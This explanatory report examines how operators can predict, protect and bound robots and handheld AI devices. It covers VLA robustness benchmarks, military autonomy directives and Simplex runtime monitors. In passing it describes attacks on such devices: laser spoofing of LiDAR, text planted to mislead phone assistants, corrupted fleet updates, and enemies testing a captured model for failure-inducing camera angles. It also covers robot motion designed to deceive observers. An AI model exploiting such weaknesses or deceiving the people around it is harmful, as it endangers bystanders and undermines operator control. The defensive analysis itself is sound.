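# Predictability, Tamper Resistance and Autonomy in Robots and Handheld AI Devices

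## What do operators need from robots and handheld AI devices?

Robots and handheld AI devices sense their surroundings, run an AI model on what they sense, and act on the result by moving something or by showing, speaking or sending something. Most well-known AI systems run in guarded data centres, but these devices work on factory floors, in streets and in pockets, where strangers can touch them, jam their radios or put something misleading in front of their cameras.

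Robots and handheld AI devices take many forms. An industrial arm is a jointed manipulator that usually stays in one place and repeats one job. A quadruped is a four-legged walking robot that carries cameras or other instruments over stairs and rubble. A humanoid has arms and a roughly human shape so that it can work in rooms and with tools made for people. A small drone is an aircraft, usually with four propellers, that one person can carry. Phones now run assistants that can read messages, make bookings and pay for them. A wearable assistant, worn as glasses, a pin or earphones, gives similar software a camera or microphone close to the owner's eyes and ears.

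The operator of a device is the person or organisation entitled to direct it and answerable for its use, such as a factory, a hospital, an infantry company or the owner of a phone. An outsider is anyone who tries to influence the device without the operator's authority. Operators want to know what their device will do and to prevent outsiders from changing or misleading it. They often also want it to keep working when nobody is there to help. These needs can compete because whatever meets them has to fit within the size, weight and power that the device can spare.

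### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose a warehouse worker tells a humanoid robot to put the blue box on the trolley. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, divides the system that handles such a request into four layers.

The request enters at the physical interaction layer, which holds the sensors, motors, power supply and low-level communication. A microphone picks up the worker's voice while cameras record the box and the trolley. The system and middleware layer turns those raw signals into data that other programs can use. It contains the operating system, the drivers for each part, and middleware, which is software that carries messages between programs. The data then goes to the algorithm and decision layer, where a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the next few positions for the arm. A VLA is a neural network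 that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. A controller, usually a much simpler and faster program, works out how hard each motor must push to reach those positions and sends commands back through the middleware and drivers to the motors. After the arm moves, the cameras record its new position and the process repeats.

Developers use the cloud-edge and data layer to train the model, send out updates and collect recordings from a whole fleet of robots. In some designs, the robot also sends part of the request to a remote computer and waits for the answer, so a lost connection stops the work.

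Feng and colleagues designed the scheme for robots and vehicles, but it also fits a phone if the last step lights a screen, plays a voice or sends a payment instead of turning a motor. They concede that the borders between layers are logical and that other divisions are useful. The usual textbook diagram of perception, planning and control is simpler, but it leaves out the cloud and updates. That is a serious omission for anyone worried about outsiders, since a person who corrupts an update never has to come near the robot.

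Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answers have no effect until somebody reads and acts on them, a robot works in a closed loop. A bad motor command moves the arm directly, and momentum can make the error worse before the next camera image arrives. Filters built for chatbots do not help much because they check text for harmful content, and Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. For example, "Put the pan on the shelf" is a dangerous instruction if the pan is full of hot oil.

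### The terms

Predictability is how well an operator can tell in advance what a device will do, when it will do it and where it will fail. It differs from reliability, though people often confuse the two. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Two delivery drones that each botch one landing in a hundred are equally reliable on average. But if one botches landings only in wind above a certain speed, and the other in no pattern that anyone can find, the operator can prevent the first drone's failures by keeping it on the ground on windy days and has no similar way to prevent the second's.

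Robustness means continuing to behave acceptably when inputs, surroundings or hardware differ from what was expected, such as when there is rain on the lens, a gear is worn or a box has an unfamiliar shape. A robust device may still be hard to predict. For example, a robot might get round a blocked corridor by a route that nobody foresaw.

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a device's hardware, software, stored model or settings. Interference disturbs or deceives a device through its sensors or radio links without changing the device itself. Jamming drowns out a signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. The difference between tampering and interference matters when someone investigates an incident. An inspector who takes a tampered robot apart can in principle find what changed, but a drone that hit a wall because it followed a false navigation signal may show no changes other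 than the crash damage.

Autonomy is the range of decisions a device makes without relying on a person or a remote computer. Jamming would stop a warehouse robot that needs no human approval but halts when it loses the link to its planning server. It would also stop a drone that carries its whole model on board but waits for a person to approve each step by radio.

### Accidents and attacks

Engineers traditionally keep safety and security apart. Safety deals with accidents, such as random faults, wear and unlucky circumstances. Security deals with deliberate acts. (Feng and colleagues note that Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both.)

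Their example of how the two overlap is LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. An attacker who fires well-timed laser pulses at the sensor can corrupt the robot's picture of what is in front of it, and an unfortunate reflection can cause the same error. The robot may then drive into a person, and nobody may be able to tell from the data inside the machine at that moment whether the cause was an attack or a reflection.

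For these reasons, Feng and colleagues merge the concepts. They define the safety of such a machine as its ability to remain controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with human intent despite faults, attacks, unusual surroundings or a badly specified model. They list recoverability separately from robustness because physical actions are mostly irreversible. A robot that has dropped something needs a way to cope with the failure, and robustness does not provide one.

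The merger makes sense for tracing how harm happens but is less helpful for estimating how likely it is. Suppose two sensors each fail, by accident and independently, in one hour out of a thousand. Both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours, which a safety engineer can reasonably call rare. But an outsider who knows about both sensors can attack them together at the worst possible moment, so multiplying the two failure rates no longer gives the probability that both fail. Safety and security measures can also conflict. A large red stop button that anyone nearby can reach makes the machine safer, but it also lets any stranger disable it.

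### Who can interfere

A device's exposure depends mostly on what kind of access people have to it, so it helps to group outsiders by access rather than motive.

A passer-by can stand in a robot's way, push it, talk to it, press its buttons, or hold something up to its camera. This matters because in a machine with a VLA, camera and microphone input goes straight to the part that determines its movements.

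Someone within radio range, even if out of sight, can jam or imitate the control link or the satellite navigation signal, or try to connect to the device over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

A remote intruder gets in over the internet through an operator's account, a manufacturer's server or the channel that delivers updates. One intrusion can reach every device that trusts the same server, whereas a passer-by mostly has to target robots one at a time.

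Suppliers are an awkward class because they had legitimate access when they made the chips, the firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware), the model or the updates. A supplier may act in bad faith, or it may itself be a victim if somebody slipped a bad component into its production.

Finally, a thief or captor has the device, along with time, tools and usually no witnesses. They can open the case and try to read the memory chips. What they learn from one captured drone may apply to every other drone of the same model.

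One person can move between these classes, as when a passer-by pockets a lost phone. Still, the classes show why two operators can want different protection for similar machines. An industrial arm inside a locked factory is at little risk from captors, but a military drone that comes down behind enemy lines is likely to be captured.

### What the US military has asked for

Some of military buyers' written requirements are public. Bruch, Laird and Everett's *Challenges for deploying man-portable robots into hostile environments* (2000) describes a tracked robot that their Navy laboratory in San Diego built with a contractor for the Army's 10th Mountain Division. Army engineers wanted it for searching tunnels and sewers, where soldiers otherwise inched forward looking for tripwires and mines. The Army's main requirements were that the robot be portable, waterproof and "soldier proof", meaning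 very rugged and reliable.

To be portable, the robot system could weigh no more than 40 pounds (18 kilograms) for each of the two soldiers carrying it. The robot also had to climb an eight-inch obstacle, run continuously in five inches of water, stay in contact over at least 200 metres of tunnel, work for two hours, and keep going after flipping over. Making it rugged conflicted with keeping it light throughout the project. With spare batteries, the finished system weighed about 100 pounds, ten pounds too many for each soldier, but it survived an accidental seven-foot fall onto concrete with only a bent shaft.

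The Army also asked that the robot have no autonomous functions. The first prototype had carried infrared and sonar sensors to help steer around obstacles while keeping to the operator's heading. After a trial in 1999, the soldiers rejected this help. In a tunnel, they wanted to creep forward, stop often to study the video, and directly control everything the robot did, so the designers removed the sensors.

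That choice made the robot predictable, since it did only what somebody told it to do, but it did not make the robot easy to use. Bruch and colleagues call training the biggest problem of the project, ahead of anything mechanical or electrical. The Army could not assign permanent operators, so each exercise began with soldiers who had received only a brief introduction. When something minor went wrong, they stopped using the robot. Many of the faults they reported turned out to be uncharged batteries, which were hard to spot because the battery boxes had no gauge.

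Neither the requirements nor the soldiers' long wish list included protection against an enemy attacking the robot itself, whether by jamming, capture or false commands. The Army also wanted any control unit to be able to take over any robot, in case an operator was lost. That is sensible in battle, but it would have made the robots harder to protect, because a captured control unit would be a bigger worry.

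Twelve years later that enemy was in the policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can do some or all of the work of choosing and attacking targets. As the Federation of American Scientists reported when it appeared, the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." It does not apply to unarmed machines, so the tunnel robot would have fallen outside it. (The most common wish among the enlisted soldiers, incidentally, was for a more lethal robot.)

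The directive requires testing that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". In effect, they must be predictable even when adversaries adapt to them. The directive also requires anti-tamper mechanisms suited to what could go wrong. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time its commander intended, it must stop the attack or request further instructions.

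The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, and most of these demands survive in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Some of the wording changed:

- In the policy paragraph of 2012, testing and training "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. In 2023 they "will provide sufficient confidence" of it. The newer phrase is more honest about what tests can deliver, although it comes without any number for how much confidence is sufficient. It would be a mistake to read too much into the change, because the 2023 chapter on testing still has the word "ensure".
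- The 2012 text warns of losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. The 2023 text speaks of unauthorised parties interfering with its operation. That is wider. A jammed drone has not passed into anyone else's control, but somebody has certainly interfered with it.
- Limits on time became limits on time and geographic area, along with other constraints that the commander sets.
- In 2012 the Pentagon had an explicit rule for lost communications. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle, meaning one that attacks only targets a person has selected, must not start choosing its own when the link fails. The 2023 text has no such sentence. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still points the same way, but a designer no longer has a separate rule about the broken link to build and test against.

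The 2023 version also defines failure broadly enough to cover both safety and security, listing coding errors and human mistakes alongside jamming, spoofing, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, the military must show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is in tension with the one for anti-tamper mechanisms, so the weapon needs a very good way of checking who is reprogramming it.

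Human Rights Watch has objected since 2012 to managing such weapons by internal policy, and has called for a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The directive contains no such ban. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it in 2023, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", and he called the revision "not a major policy change". Officials can also ask for a waiver of the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Better testing addresses the worry that a weapon will misbehave, but not the objection that a machine should not choose what to attack.

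In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to June 5, which puts the deadline at September 3. It describes the directive as being on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, although the 2012 version would eventually have expired unless the Pentagon renewed it. Anyone who needs the current wording should check for a version later than the 2023 one.

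The order also requires agencies to ensure that no adversary *and no commercial entity*, including the supplier, can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement came a few months after a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, when the company refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon saw these safeguards as outside control over its equipment.

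Official enthusiasm for autonomy has grown a great deal since the tunnel robots. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 targeting doctrine in which the Pentagon foresees systems where AI starts actions and people monitor them, partly because of the speed of future warfare. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Army guidance of October 1, 2026 calls for faster fielding of autonomous reconnaissance and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Army engineers who had just driven a robot through a tunnel in 1999 refused any computer help for similar work. The 2026 plans come from headquarters, so they don't show that soldiers have changed their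 minds.

Written requirements also don't always reach the people who build the systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the three "don't know" answers are discouraging, because operators rely on monitoring to find out when a device no longer behaves as it did in testing.

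### Hospitals, warehouses, police forces and phone owners

Civilian operators have the same basic needs in different proportions, and the proportions follow from where the device works and who is around it.

A hospital robot that delivers medicines travels through busy corridors, where many of the people are ill, hurried or very young. Staff need to know which way it will turn when it meets a bed, and its drawer must stay locked to everyone but the right nurse. If the robot loses its connection in a lift, it must not simply stop in the doorway. A warehouse can keep strangers out, so it has more reason to worry about remote intruders and suppliers. A single bad update could halt every robot in the building at once. A police force has to expect people with a motive to jam, trick or grab its drone. It also has to account for its actions in public, so it needs to know that nobody has altered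 the recordings.

A phone's owner is its operator by the definition above, but the manufacturer decides what the software does and when it changes. Unlike an army, an individual buyer cannot write demands into a contract and gets only what is on offer and what civil law guarantees. For the owner, predictability means that the assistant does not send a message, spend money or pass on a recording when the owner does not expect it. Theft is a common danger, and text that a stranger has planted in a message or web page may mislead an assistant that reads it. An owner who replaces the phone's software is not tampering in the sense used here, but a protection that cannot tell the owner from a thief will treat both the same way.

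The table sets the main needs against the devices, with a typical operator for each.

| Device and operator | What the operator must foresee | Tampering to guard against | Interference to guard against | What it must do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm, factory | Its path and its stopping distance | Altered programs or speed limits | Blocked or dazzled safety sensors | Stop when a person comes too close |
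| Tunnel robot of 2000, Army engineers | The effect of each command | None in the written requirements | None in the written requirements | Nothing, at the Army's request |
| Quadruped, police force | Its route and its behaviour near crowds | Seizure, altered recordings | Jammed control link, misleading objects | Keep its balance, avoid obstacles |
| Humanoid, warehouse | Its reach, its grip and the force it uses | Corrupted updates across a fleet | Misleading labels or voices | Finish or safely abandon a lift |
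| Small drone, military unit | Where it will fly and when it will turn back | Capture after a crash | Jamming and spoofing of control and navigation | Stay in the air, navigate, land |
| Phone, its owner | When the assistant will act, and with which data | Theft, malicious software | Planted text, false networks | Basic functions without a network |
| Wearable assistant, its owner | When it records and what it sends | Loss or theft | Other people's voices, planted text | Stop recording on command |

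## When can an operator predict what a machine will do?

Operators may want to predict different things about a robot. Someone walking past a robot arm wants to know its next movement, such as whether it will swing left or right of a crate. Someone loading a conveyor in step with the arm cares about its timing. A supervisor in an office may care only about the outcome, meaning whether the box ends up on the trolley. Whoever decides where to use the robot needs to know the conditions under which it fails, such as glossy packaging or a bumped camera.

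An operator who can predict how a machine will move can't always predict whether it will complete its task, and the reverse is also true. A robot arm that replays a recorded motion moves the same way every time, but it will miss a box that is a hand's width from its usual place. A delivery drone that picks its own route may be almost certain to arrive, even though nobody can predict which streets it will fly over.

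### Predictable and legible motion

Much of the work on the next movement imagines a person standing beside the robot and watching it. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that people tend to run together. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. It is legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. (This sense of "predictable" is narrower than the one used so far, since it covers only movement and takes the goal as known.)

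Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn both definitions into probabilities. They assume that people expect a robot to be efficient, and they represent efficiency by a cost, such as the length of the path. The cheapest path is the one the observer expects, and other paths become exponentially less probable as their cost rises:

P(path | goal) ∝ e^(−cost of path)

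For legibility, the observer has seen only the first part of the path and reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought each goal was before anything moved. P(path so far | goal) is the share of paths to that goal, weighted by their probability, that begin with the path so far. A motion is more legible the sooner the true goal becomes clearly the most probable.

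Suppose a red box and a blue box stand 20 centimetres apart on a table, with the blue box on the right. The robot's hand starts 40 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them and reaches for the blue box. The cost of a path is its length in units of 5 centimetres, and both boxes are equally likely to be the target at first. To keep the arithmetic short, the example counts only the shortest way of finishing each reach.

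The most predictable path to the blue box is the straight line, which is 41.2 centimetres long. After 20 centimetres, the hand is 21.2 centimetres from the blue box and 25.4 from the red one. The odds on blue are then e^((25.4 − 21.2)/5), or about 2.3 to 1, so the observer is 70% sure that blue is the goal. If the hand instead sets off at 45 degrees to the right for 20 centimetres before turning towards the blue box, it is 26.2 centimetres from blue and 35.4 from red at the turn, and the observer is 86% sure. This second path makes the robot's goal clearer but is less predictable, because it is 5 centimetres longer than the straight line and therefore only 37% as probable.

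In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa limited how much a robot could exaggerate its motion to signal its goal. They set a "trust region", which capped how far the path could stray from the expected one. In their studies with novice users, exaggeration within this region made the goal easier to read. Beyond it, people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal.

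The model's weak point is that it needs the cost function each observer expects the robot to minimise. Dragan and Srinivasa call finding this function a key challenge, and a nurse and a robotics engineer may well expect different things. The definitions also assume that somebody is watching the robot, so they are of little use to the operator of a drone two kilometres away.

### Predicting the result instead of the path

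*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) uses a wider definition that does not depend on an observer. It defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. The paper considers it impractical, and often undesirable, to foresee every step an AI system takes, since people use AI partly to get results they could not have produced themselves. Predicting where the system will succeed is more realistic.

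They illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. System A's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. Predicting how C or D will perform requires knowing both. E and F do badly in some conditions, but no simple formula captures which ones, and there may be no pattern at all. The owner of A can therefore avoid the conditions in which it does badly, while the owner of F can't, as with the two delivery drones that botch their landings.

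Zhou and colleagues therefore propose building a second model solely to predict whether the first will succeed. It estimates the probability of success from facts about the task, such as the route and the weather. If the probability is too low, the operator declines the task. Unlike a confidence score that a robot produces about itself, this prediction can come before the robot starts and from a separate program made by another supplier.

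They argue that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. That is too strong as a general rule, because a robot that fails at everything is perfectly predictable, and elsewhere they more sensibly describe a trade-off. But they are right that an operator who can choose which jobs to give a machine should not choose the machine by its average performance. Someone within reach of the arm still needs the narrower kind of predictability, because knowing that the box has a 99% chance of reaching the trolley does not help them avoid the arm's elbow.

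### Why learned controllers are harder to foresee

The first industrial robots followed rules that engineers had written. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo et al., 2026) describes those machines as having little autonomy but behaviour predictable enough for systematic design and validation. A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns its behaviour from recorded demonstrations and stores it in a very large set of numbers. Nobody can work out from those numbers what the robot will do, so engineers have to test the robot to find out.

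Many VLAs, including the widely used π0 family, also start from random numbers and refine them into a short run of movements, so two attempts at the same task from the same starting position can differ. Engineers can remove this randomness by fixing the numbers in advance or by choosing a model such as OpenVLA-OFT, which computes its movements directly. The robot still will not repeat itself exactly, because no two camera images are quite the same, and in a closed loop a slightly different first movement leads to a different second image.

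Ma and colleagues add four reasons why machines with bodies are hard to keep safe. The most important for prediction is that the same action has different results in different physical states. In control theory notation, s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), so the next state of the world depends on the present state s as well as the action a. If a robot pushes a mug five centimetres to the right in the middle of a table, the mug moves five centimetres. The same push makes the mug fall if it is near the edge, or spills the coffee if it is full. The robot's sensors may not detect some of what decides the result, such as friction or weight. Ma and colleagues conclude that checking an action before the robot carries it out cannot be enough.

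This is a matter of physics and was equally true of the old robot arms. Factories controlled the state by using clamps and guides to put every part in the same place. Customers buy learned controllers so that they can do without the clamps, but the state then varies again.

Ma and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, point out that a plan can be correct as language and still be unsafe. They also argue that errors grow from perception to planning to movement, largely because each part of the system rarely passes on how uncertain its output is. A vision program may assign a 60% probability to having found a mug but pass on only the mug's position, and the arm then moves as fast as if there were no doubt. Steps that are each safe can also be dangerous in combination, as when a robot stacks boxes until the pile leans. Ma and colleagues gather these arguments from earlier studies and do not measure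 how often each problem occurs.

### Moving the camera

Laboratories have measured how VLAs react to ordinary changes rather than attacks. Most of these tests start from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, in four suites of ten, in which a robot arm moves objects such as bowls and boxes. Good models now succeed in well over 90% of attempts. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one of seven things at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image quality or the arrangement of objects. They tested ten models and built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks.

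*StellaVLA* (2026) compares its model, StellaVLA, with two of those models. The table shows success rates for all three, which were trained only on the standard tasks.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | StellaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| Camera position and angle | 59.7% | 15.8% | 70.5% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 74.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 95.3% |
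| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 95.7% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 95.2% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 79.3% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for some of them, but the camera could be twice as far away or moved as much as 75 degrees around the scene. Even so, the order of the rows would surprise most operators. A person barely notices working under a different lamp or from a different chair, while π0 copes with new lighting but mostly fails when the camera is in a new position.

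The models handled changes in wording well because they were largely ignoring the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task anyway. The robot had learned what people usually want in that scene, so an operator would have predicted its behavior better from the training tasks than from the instruction.

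Training on more varied scenes helps. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its total score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was changed.

A year later the totals are higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on the same benchmark, 2.1 points above π0.5, a successor to π0. Its model reached 96.2% when the arm started in a new pose, so at least one system has largely overcome a weakness that seemed persistent in 2025. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remain hard for it. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on viewpoint. With four camera views instead of the usual one or two, its model's success rate fell only from 95.70% to 95.15% when the cameras moved to positions it had not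 trained on. Extra cameras cost money and use computing power, but they may be worthwhile for a fixed arm in a factory.

The results so far concern what the camera sees. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests changes to the robot's set-up, including worn gripper pads, commands that come out too strong or too weak, and a slightly wrong calibration between camera and arm. It covers nine models and 881,500 simulated attempts, with each of eleven changes applied at five levels of severity. The success rate across the eight models that ran every suite was 93% with nothing changed, 91% at the mildest level, 77% at the middle one and 51% at the most severe. At the mildest level, the camera is twisted by two degrees or the commands are 5% off. The models therefore tolerate the sort of drift that a careful maintenance crew would allow, but drift that nobody corrects is a greater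 risk for operators.

Changing how often a model issues commands can sharply reduce its success. Cui and colleagues took models trained to issue commands 20 times a second and ran the control loop at other rates, from 5 to 100 times a second. A computer that slows down as it heats up can cause a similar change. The success rate of Cosmos Policy fell from 97% to 42% on average, while that of π0.5 fell only from 97% to 85%. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on altered images did better than the ordinary version when the camera moved, but no better when the control rate changed.

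### Successful runs that look different

Success rates also don't show how a robot completed a task. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) compares only successful runs, some on standard LIBERO tasks and others on altered ones. In one example, the robot drops a bowl, picks it up again and puts it on the plate. The benchmark counts this as a success, but a hospital would count it as a failure if the bowl had held soup.

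The study measured how long each run took, how far the gripper opened and closed in total, and how jerky the movement was (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes). When the camera was moved in one test suite, π0.5 succeeded in 69.7% of runs and another model, VLANeXt, in 68.0%. But π0.5's successful runs typically took 22.5% longer than usual, with 24.1% more jerk and 37.8% more gripper movement. For VLANeXt, the increases were 4.2%, 3.2% and 2.5%. An operator who compared only the success rates would have seen no reason to prefer either model, but people working beside the robots would have found VLANeXt much easier to anticipate.

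Moving the camera also made successful runs vary more in every model and suite tested. This included OpenVLA-OFT, which does not sample at random, so choosing such a model does not prevent the added variation. Some of it must come from the design of the test, because the altered runs pool many camera positions and the standard runs use one. Changing the lighting sometimes made successful runs more alike. Higham and colleagues suggest that the robot may have lost its ability to recover from a bad grasp, so that only the clean runs still succeeded.

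Their times come from the simulator's clock and leave out how long the model takes to compute its answer. On a real robot, an operator has to foresee that delay too. Like the benchmark scores above, their results come entirely from simulation, with one type of arm at a table. They are better evidence of which changes hurt performance than of how often a given robot will fail in a particular kitchen.

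### Forecasting a failure

The standard benchmark score is a poor predictor of what a machine will do, though buyers usually rely on it. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six models on LIBERO and then on six of the changes from LIBERO-Plus. The model with the best standard score, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, dropped to 73.91% under the changes and to 40.22% when the camera moved. The model that scored highest under the changes, at 85.31%, had scored lower than several others on the standard tasks.

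A profile of each model by type of change works better. From the results of Cui and colleagues, for example, a buyer could learn that the model X-VLA performs almost as well with a wrong camera-to-arm calibration (97% success against 98%) but drops to about 30% when somebody remounts the camera. An operator who knows this can check the camera mount before every shift and not worry too much about the calibration. The owner of Zhou and colleagues' system A has the same kind of knowledge about winding roads.

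Such profiles become less reliable when several things change at once. If a moved camera alone leaves 60% of runs successful and image noise alone leaves 80%, an operator might multiply the two and expect 48% with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and found that success rates were consistently lower than multiplication predicts. Conditions at real sites rarely change one at a time. A new warehouse has different lamps and shelves and a camera installed by a different technician, and nobody can test every combination.

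The remaining option is to monitor the robot while it works and stop it when something looks wrong. Ma and colleagues review attempts to do this with force sensors, which detect when a gripper slips or hits something. The signals are noisy, and normal and abnormal readings are so hard to tell apart that false alarms repeatedly take the robot out of service. Methods based on unusual motion have trouble detecting slow wear. Under extreme conditions, even a good detector can respond too late.

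Because most runs succeed, a failure detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a robot fails in 5 runs out of 100, and a detector catches four of those failures but also raises the alarm in a tenth of the good runs. It will raise 13 or 14 alarms, and about seven in ten will be false. Obvious warning signs also do not cleanly separate failures from successes. Higham and colleagues found more jerk in runs that went on to succeed, so a detector that reacted to jerk alone would interrupt many of them.

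A learned forecaster must also be trained on examples. If these come from the same scenes as the robot's training, a moved camera that causes the robot to make mistakes may also make the forecaster unreliable. A developer who offers a forecaster should show how often it misses failures and raises false alarms at sites that were not used to train either program.

### Being predictable to an enemy

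Blackburn, Laird and Everett (2001) pointed out in *Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Lessons Learned* that predictability can get a robot destroyed in war. They worked at the Navy laboratory behind the tunnel robot and collected lessons from more than 50 experts on ground robots. They argue that an enemy who is unsure of a robot's next move is less likely to prepare the right countermove. Operators "prefer to accurately predict and control the behavior of their robots," which makes for safe, if limited, operation among friendly forces but becomes a liability among hostile ones. Blackburn, Laird and Everett conclude that robots for tactical use must have some uncertainty built into their controllers.

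This was one of ten issues that Blackburn and colleagues added as their own view, warning that not everyone would agree. They offer no experiment to support it, but the basic observation is hard to dispute, since a supply robot that takes the same track at the same hour every day is easy to ambush.

One natural reply is that the operator and the enemy need not know the same things. Suppose a supply robot has four routes, all tested and all taking between 20 and 25 minutes, and picks one at random each morning. The operator knows the outcome and the timing to within five minutes, and knows that the robot will stay on one of four tracks. An enemy with a single ambush party has one chance in four of choosing the right track. The operator can do better still if the robot draws its choices from a random-number generator that starts from a secret number. Anyone who holds the secret can calculate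 tomorrow's route, and someone who has only watched the robot for a month cannot. (A captured robot could give the secret away, so each robot needs its own.)

The reply works in this case because the robot's movement is random within limits while its timing and outcome stay nearly fixed. It also fits the Pentagon's demand that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, which need not mean that every turn is known in advance. But if all four routes cross the same bridge, the enemy can wait there. Each extra route also needs its own testing, and since combined changes do more harm than their separate effects suggest, a good result on three routes is weak evidence about a fourth.

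Surprising the enemy works much less well at close quarters, because a soldier walking beside the robot sees the same motion as an enemy with binoculars. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception, where the robot moves so that an observer infers the wrong goal. In the example with the two boxes, a hand that set off at 45 degrees to the left would leave the observer 86% sure that it was reaching for the red one. A colleague about to pick up the blue box would be just as misled, unless somebody had told them the goal beforehand. A robot should therefore move as people expect when it is near its own side, and move unexpectedly only where the enemy alone is watching.

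The unpredictability of a learned controller does not give an army the same protection. The supply robot's randomness helps because the operator chose the options and the enemy does not know which one was picked at random. A VLA's failures may surprise the operator and still be repeatable, so an enemy who buys or captures the same model can test which camera angles make it fail, and may end up predicting the robot better than its owner does. The reply holds only if something other than the learned controller keeps the robot within the limits the operator is counting on.

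## How can a learned controller be kept within known limits?

Engineers usually leave the learned controller unchanged and put a simpler program, called a runtime monitor, between it and the motors. The monitor is checked separately, and it overrides the controller's commands when the robot nears a limit. The operator still can't predict every command a vision-language-action (VLA) model will issue, but if the monitor works, they can know some things the robot won't do.

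### Two controllers and a switch

Simplex, a design from the 1990s, has three parts. A complex controller does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. A safety controller performs worse but is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively. A decision module chooses which of the two drives the motors. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that such designs matter more as controllers come to rely on machine learning.

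*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the sequence for a drone. Both controllers receive the same sensor readings, and each computes its own motor commands. In normal flight, the decision module passes on the complex controller's commands. It also compares the drone's state with a safety envelope, the range of states the designers consider safe. If a fault or an attack pushes the drone outside the envelope, the module switches to the safety controller.

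The envelope must exclude states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure can no longer be avoided. For example, no controller can prevent a collision if a robot is 10 centimetres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines a state as recoverable only if the safety controller could take over in that state and keep the system safe from then on. Because the decision module checks the state at intervals, designers often shrink the recoverable region further, by the most that the state can change between two checks.

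The module also needs a rule for switching back to the complex controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it switches back once the system is both safe and stable. If it did so as soon as the system was safe, the complex controller might immediately cause the same problem again, and the robot would switch abruptly back and forth between the two controllers.

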